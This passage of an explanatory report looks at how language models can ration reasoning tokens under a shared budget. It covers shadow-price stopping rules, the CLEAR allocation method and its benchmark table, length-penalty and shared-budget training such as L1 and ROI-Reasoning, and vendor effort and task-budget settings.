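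The value of an extra token in the budget also changes during an exam. If the early questions take fewer tokens than expected, more of the budget remains for the later ones, so an extra token is worth less and the model should think longer about each remaining question. Unused tokens have no value after the last question, so an extra token is worth nothing there unless the budget runs out. The confidence a model should require before it stops thinking can therefore rise or fall as the exam goes on.

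### When accuracy stays flat before it rises

Equal marginal gains guarantee the best allocation only if every accuracy curve flattens steadily from the start. Suppose two questions each need 1,000 tokens before accuracy rises at all, and the budget is 1,500. If each gets 750 tokens, accuracy rises on neither. The marginal gains are equal because both are zero, but giving all 1,500 tokens to one question would raise its accuracy.

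Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, adapt the rule to such curves. They describe the value of t tokens on a question as zero up to a starting point τ, and after it as

φ(t) = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)).

The value rises at a rate of α at first, peaks at 1/β tokens past τ and then declines. Setting its slope equal to λ gives the best stopping point,

t* = τ + (1/β)[1 − W(λe/α)],

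where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·eʷ. A second condition handles the flat start: the whole attempt must be worth its price, so φ(t*) must exceed λt*. If it doesn't, the question should get no tokens at all.

Suppose accuracy peaks at 90% when the model has written 2,000 tokens past the starting point, τ. If a thousand tokens would add 0.2 right answers on other questions, the model should stop about 1,360 tokens past τ, with 84% accuracy. That accuracy justifies at most 4,200 tokens in total, so the question is worth attempting only if τ is below about 2,850. A question with τ = 2,500 should get about 3,860 tokens, and one with τ = 3,000 should get none. If a thousand tokens would add only 0.1 right answers elsewhere, the limit on τ rises to about 7,200.

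The tokens spent before accuracy rises act like the overhead in the reward rate. If the model has more identical questions of this kind than its budget can cover, it should give each one it attempts the number of tokens t that maximizes φ(t)/t. The shadow price then equals the reward rate.

Wan and colleagues' method, CLEAR, searches for a price at which total demand for tokens matches the budget. Demand drops suddenly whenever the price rises enough to rule out another question, so there may be no price that matches the budget exactly, although Wan and colleagues argue that there is exactly one. With hundreds of questions, the gap between demand and the budget is small.

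CLEAR uses a small language model to predict the length of each question's solution, and takes this prediction as τ. It uses the same α and β for all questions, so each question it accepts gets its predicted length plus the same extra allowance, and the questions with the longest predictions get no tokens.

The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. The models write out their steps but aren't trained for long reasoning, so the budgets are small.

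| Policy | 256 tokens per question on average | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 3.0% | 12.4% | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| Limits proportional to predicted length | 0.6% | 4.6% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| Shortest predicted solutions first | 14.2% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| CLEAR | 14.6% | 16.4% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| Shortest actual solutions first | 19.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

At 256 tokens, proportional limits did worse than equal ones because they cut nearly every solution short. CLEAR used the same predictions but skipped questions that didn't fit the budget, and scored 14.6%. Accepting the shortest predicted solutions until the budget ran out worked almost as well. Replacing φ with either of two other curve shapes also gave nearly the same results. The experiment therefore strongly supports skipping some questions when tokens are scarce, but hardly tests whether marginal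 gains should be equal among the rest.

The advantage was largest, 24 points, at 256 tokens with mostly easy problems. At 2,048 tokens, it was at most 1.4 points for any mix of problems. On three sets of programming tasks, CLEAR beat equal limits by 3.6 to 6.5 points.

The evidence that φ declines after its peak is weaker. Some of it comes from grouping sampled answers by length, and long answers may be less accurate because those attempts were already going badly. Such a comparison doesn't show that allowing more tokens lowers accuracy.

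### How a model could learn the price

An ordinary prompt contains one question and no information about how much reward the tokens would bring if used on other questions. The model has to learn that value in training or get it from a setting.

Training that rewards only correctness puts almost no penalty on extra tokens up to the length limit. Any token that raises the chance of a right answer, however slightly, raises the expected reward. A model that gives up after 500 tokens gets the same reward as one that fails after 30,000, so the reward doesn't encourage giving up early.

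Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add a length penalty. The prompt asks for a certain number of tokens, and the reward is

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|,

with α = 0.0003. Writing 1,000 tokens too many loses 0.3 right answers, six times the price in the jump model. But writing 1,000 too few loses just as much, so the penalty teaches the model to hit a target and not to weigh the value of each token. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model came within about 3% of the requested length on average in mathematics, and so spent about the same on easy and hard problems.

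A second version treats the requested length as a maximum. A right answer at exactly that length earns 0.5, a shorter one earns up to 1, and a longer one earns less, down to 0. This model was often more accurate than the first while using up to half as many tokens, because it could finish easy problems early. But a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up on a hopeless question before the length at which even a right answer would earn 0. A penalty on every token, whether the answer is right or wrong, would reward giving up sooner.

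Developers use length penalties in production models too. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, with requested lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes reasoning modes each trained with its own length penalty and context window. Yet the two DeepSeek-V4 models hardly responded to point values in the exams, so training with a length penalty on separate questions may not teach a model to divide tokens between them.

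*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model with a shared budget. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, answers three mathematics problems in a fixed order with 1,024 tokens in total. Before each problem, it either decides to skip it or predicts whether the solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more.

The first stage of training uses the model's own sampled solutions, labeling each correct one with its actual length and teaching the model to skip problems for which every sample was wrong. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each correct answer whose length falls in the predicted range. Skipping a problem earns nothing directly, but it leaves tokens for later problems. Because the task already includes this opportunity cost, the reward needs no explicit penalty for using tokens.

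When hard problems came first and the budget was only 512 tokens, training raised the score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. Putting hard problems first instead of easy ones lowered the untrained model's score by 73%, but the trained model's by only 14%. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, fell by 68%, so general ability doesn't prevent this drop.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, without cost predictions, worked about as well as the full method at the training budget of 1,024 tokens. With hard problems first, it scored 1.15 and the full method scored 1.12. At 512 tokens, which neither had trained on, it scored 0.51 and the full method scored 0.93. A correctness reward can therefore teach a model to ration tokens if the questions share a budget during training, but cost predictions help when the budget is smaller than the one used in training.

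Not all of the improvement comes from rationing. Even with 4,096 tokens for three problems, where the budget no longer limited the scores, the trained model got 38% of the marks in one ordering and the untrained model got 23%. With this method, the model also decides whether to skip a problem before starting it, whereas a model following the reward-rate rule would often start a doubtful problem and abandon it after a while without progress.

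Zhao and colleagues also avoid a side effect of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so it discourages each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token in a 1,000-token one. This could make long wrong answers more common, even though they earn no extra reward.

### Effort settings as prices

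The effort settings of current products could let users set how much benefit a further token must bring for the model to keep thinking. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max". At a lower level, the model still thinks about difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher one. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, depending on the model, and says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any given level. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes thinking levels as relative guidelines rather than guarantees about tokens. DeepSeek's setting can be finer. A prompt template reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash an effort value of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100.

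These settings are more like a penalty on each token than a cap, because the model can use different amounts on different questions at the same level. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* describes the extremes: at "low", the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "max", it always thinks, with no limit on depth. The top level in effect sets the penalty to zero. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic warns that "max" often brings only a small gain over the level below.

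No developer states how many right answers a thousand tokens should be worth at each effort level. Anthropic advises customers to test several levels on their own tasks, and OpenAI recommends its second-highest level only where such tests show enough benefit to justify the extra latency and cost. Customers therefore have to find a suitable trade-off between right answers and tokens by trial and error, much as one searches for the best reward rate.

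If an effort setting works as a minimum gain per token, below which the model stops thinking, then a higher setting lowers that minimum. Each added token should bring less than the old minimum and at least the new one, so gains per added token should be similar across different kinds of question. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared accuracy and token use between settings. Raising GPT-5.2 from "medium" to "xhigh" increased accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.3 points, and the paper's figures imply that it used a little over twice as many tokens. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by 1.5 points with nearly six times as many tokens. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell by 0.5 points with more than three times as many.

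These multiples don't show the gain per token, because chains start at different lengths on different tests. The drop on LiveCodeBench is also small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond when its setting went from "high" to "max", but that is only about three of the 198 questions. A better test would run the same questions many times at two settings and compare the accuracy gained per extra token on easy and hard questions.

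A fixed effort level also can't adjust as a budget runs out. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a separate setting for agents, in which the model sees a running count of the tokens left for a whole task. The count covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final text. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. The budget is advisory, so a model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

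Anthropic notes that thinking shrinks as this budget runs down. Whether thinking should shrink depends on how much work is left. An agent with 5,000 tokens left should think briefly at each step if ten steps remain, but if only one remains, it can use all the tokens on that step if they improve the result. Researchers could test whether an agent takes this into account by giving it the same step with the same number of tokens left and varying how much work follows.
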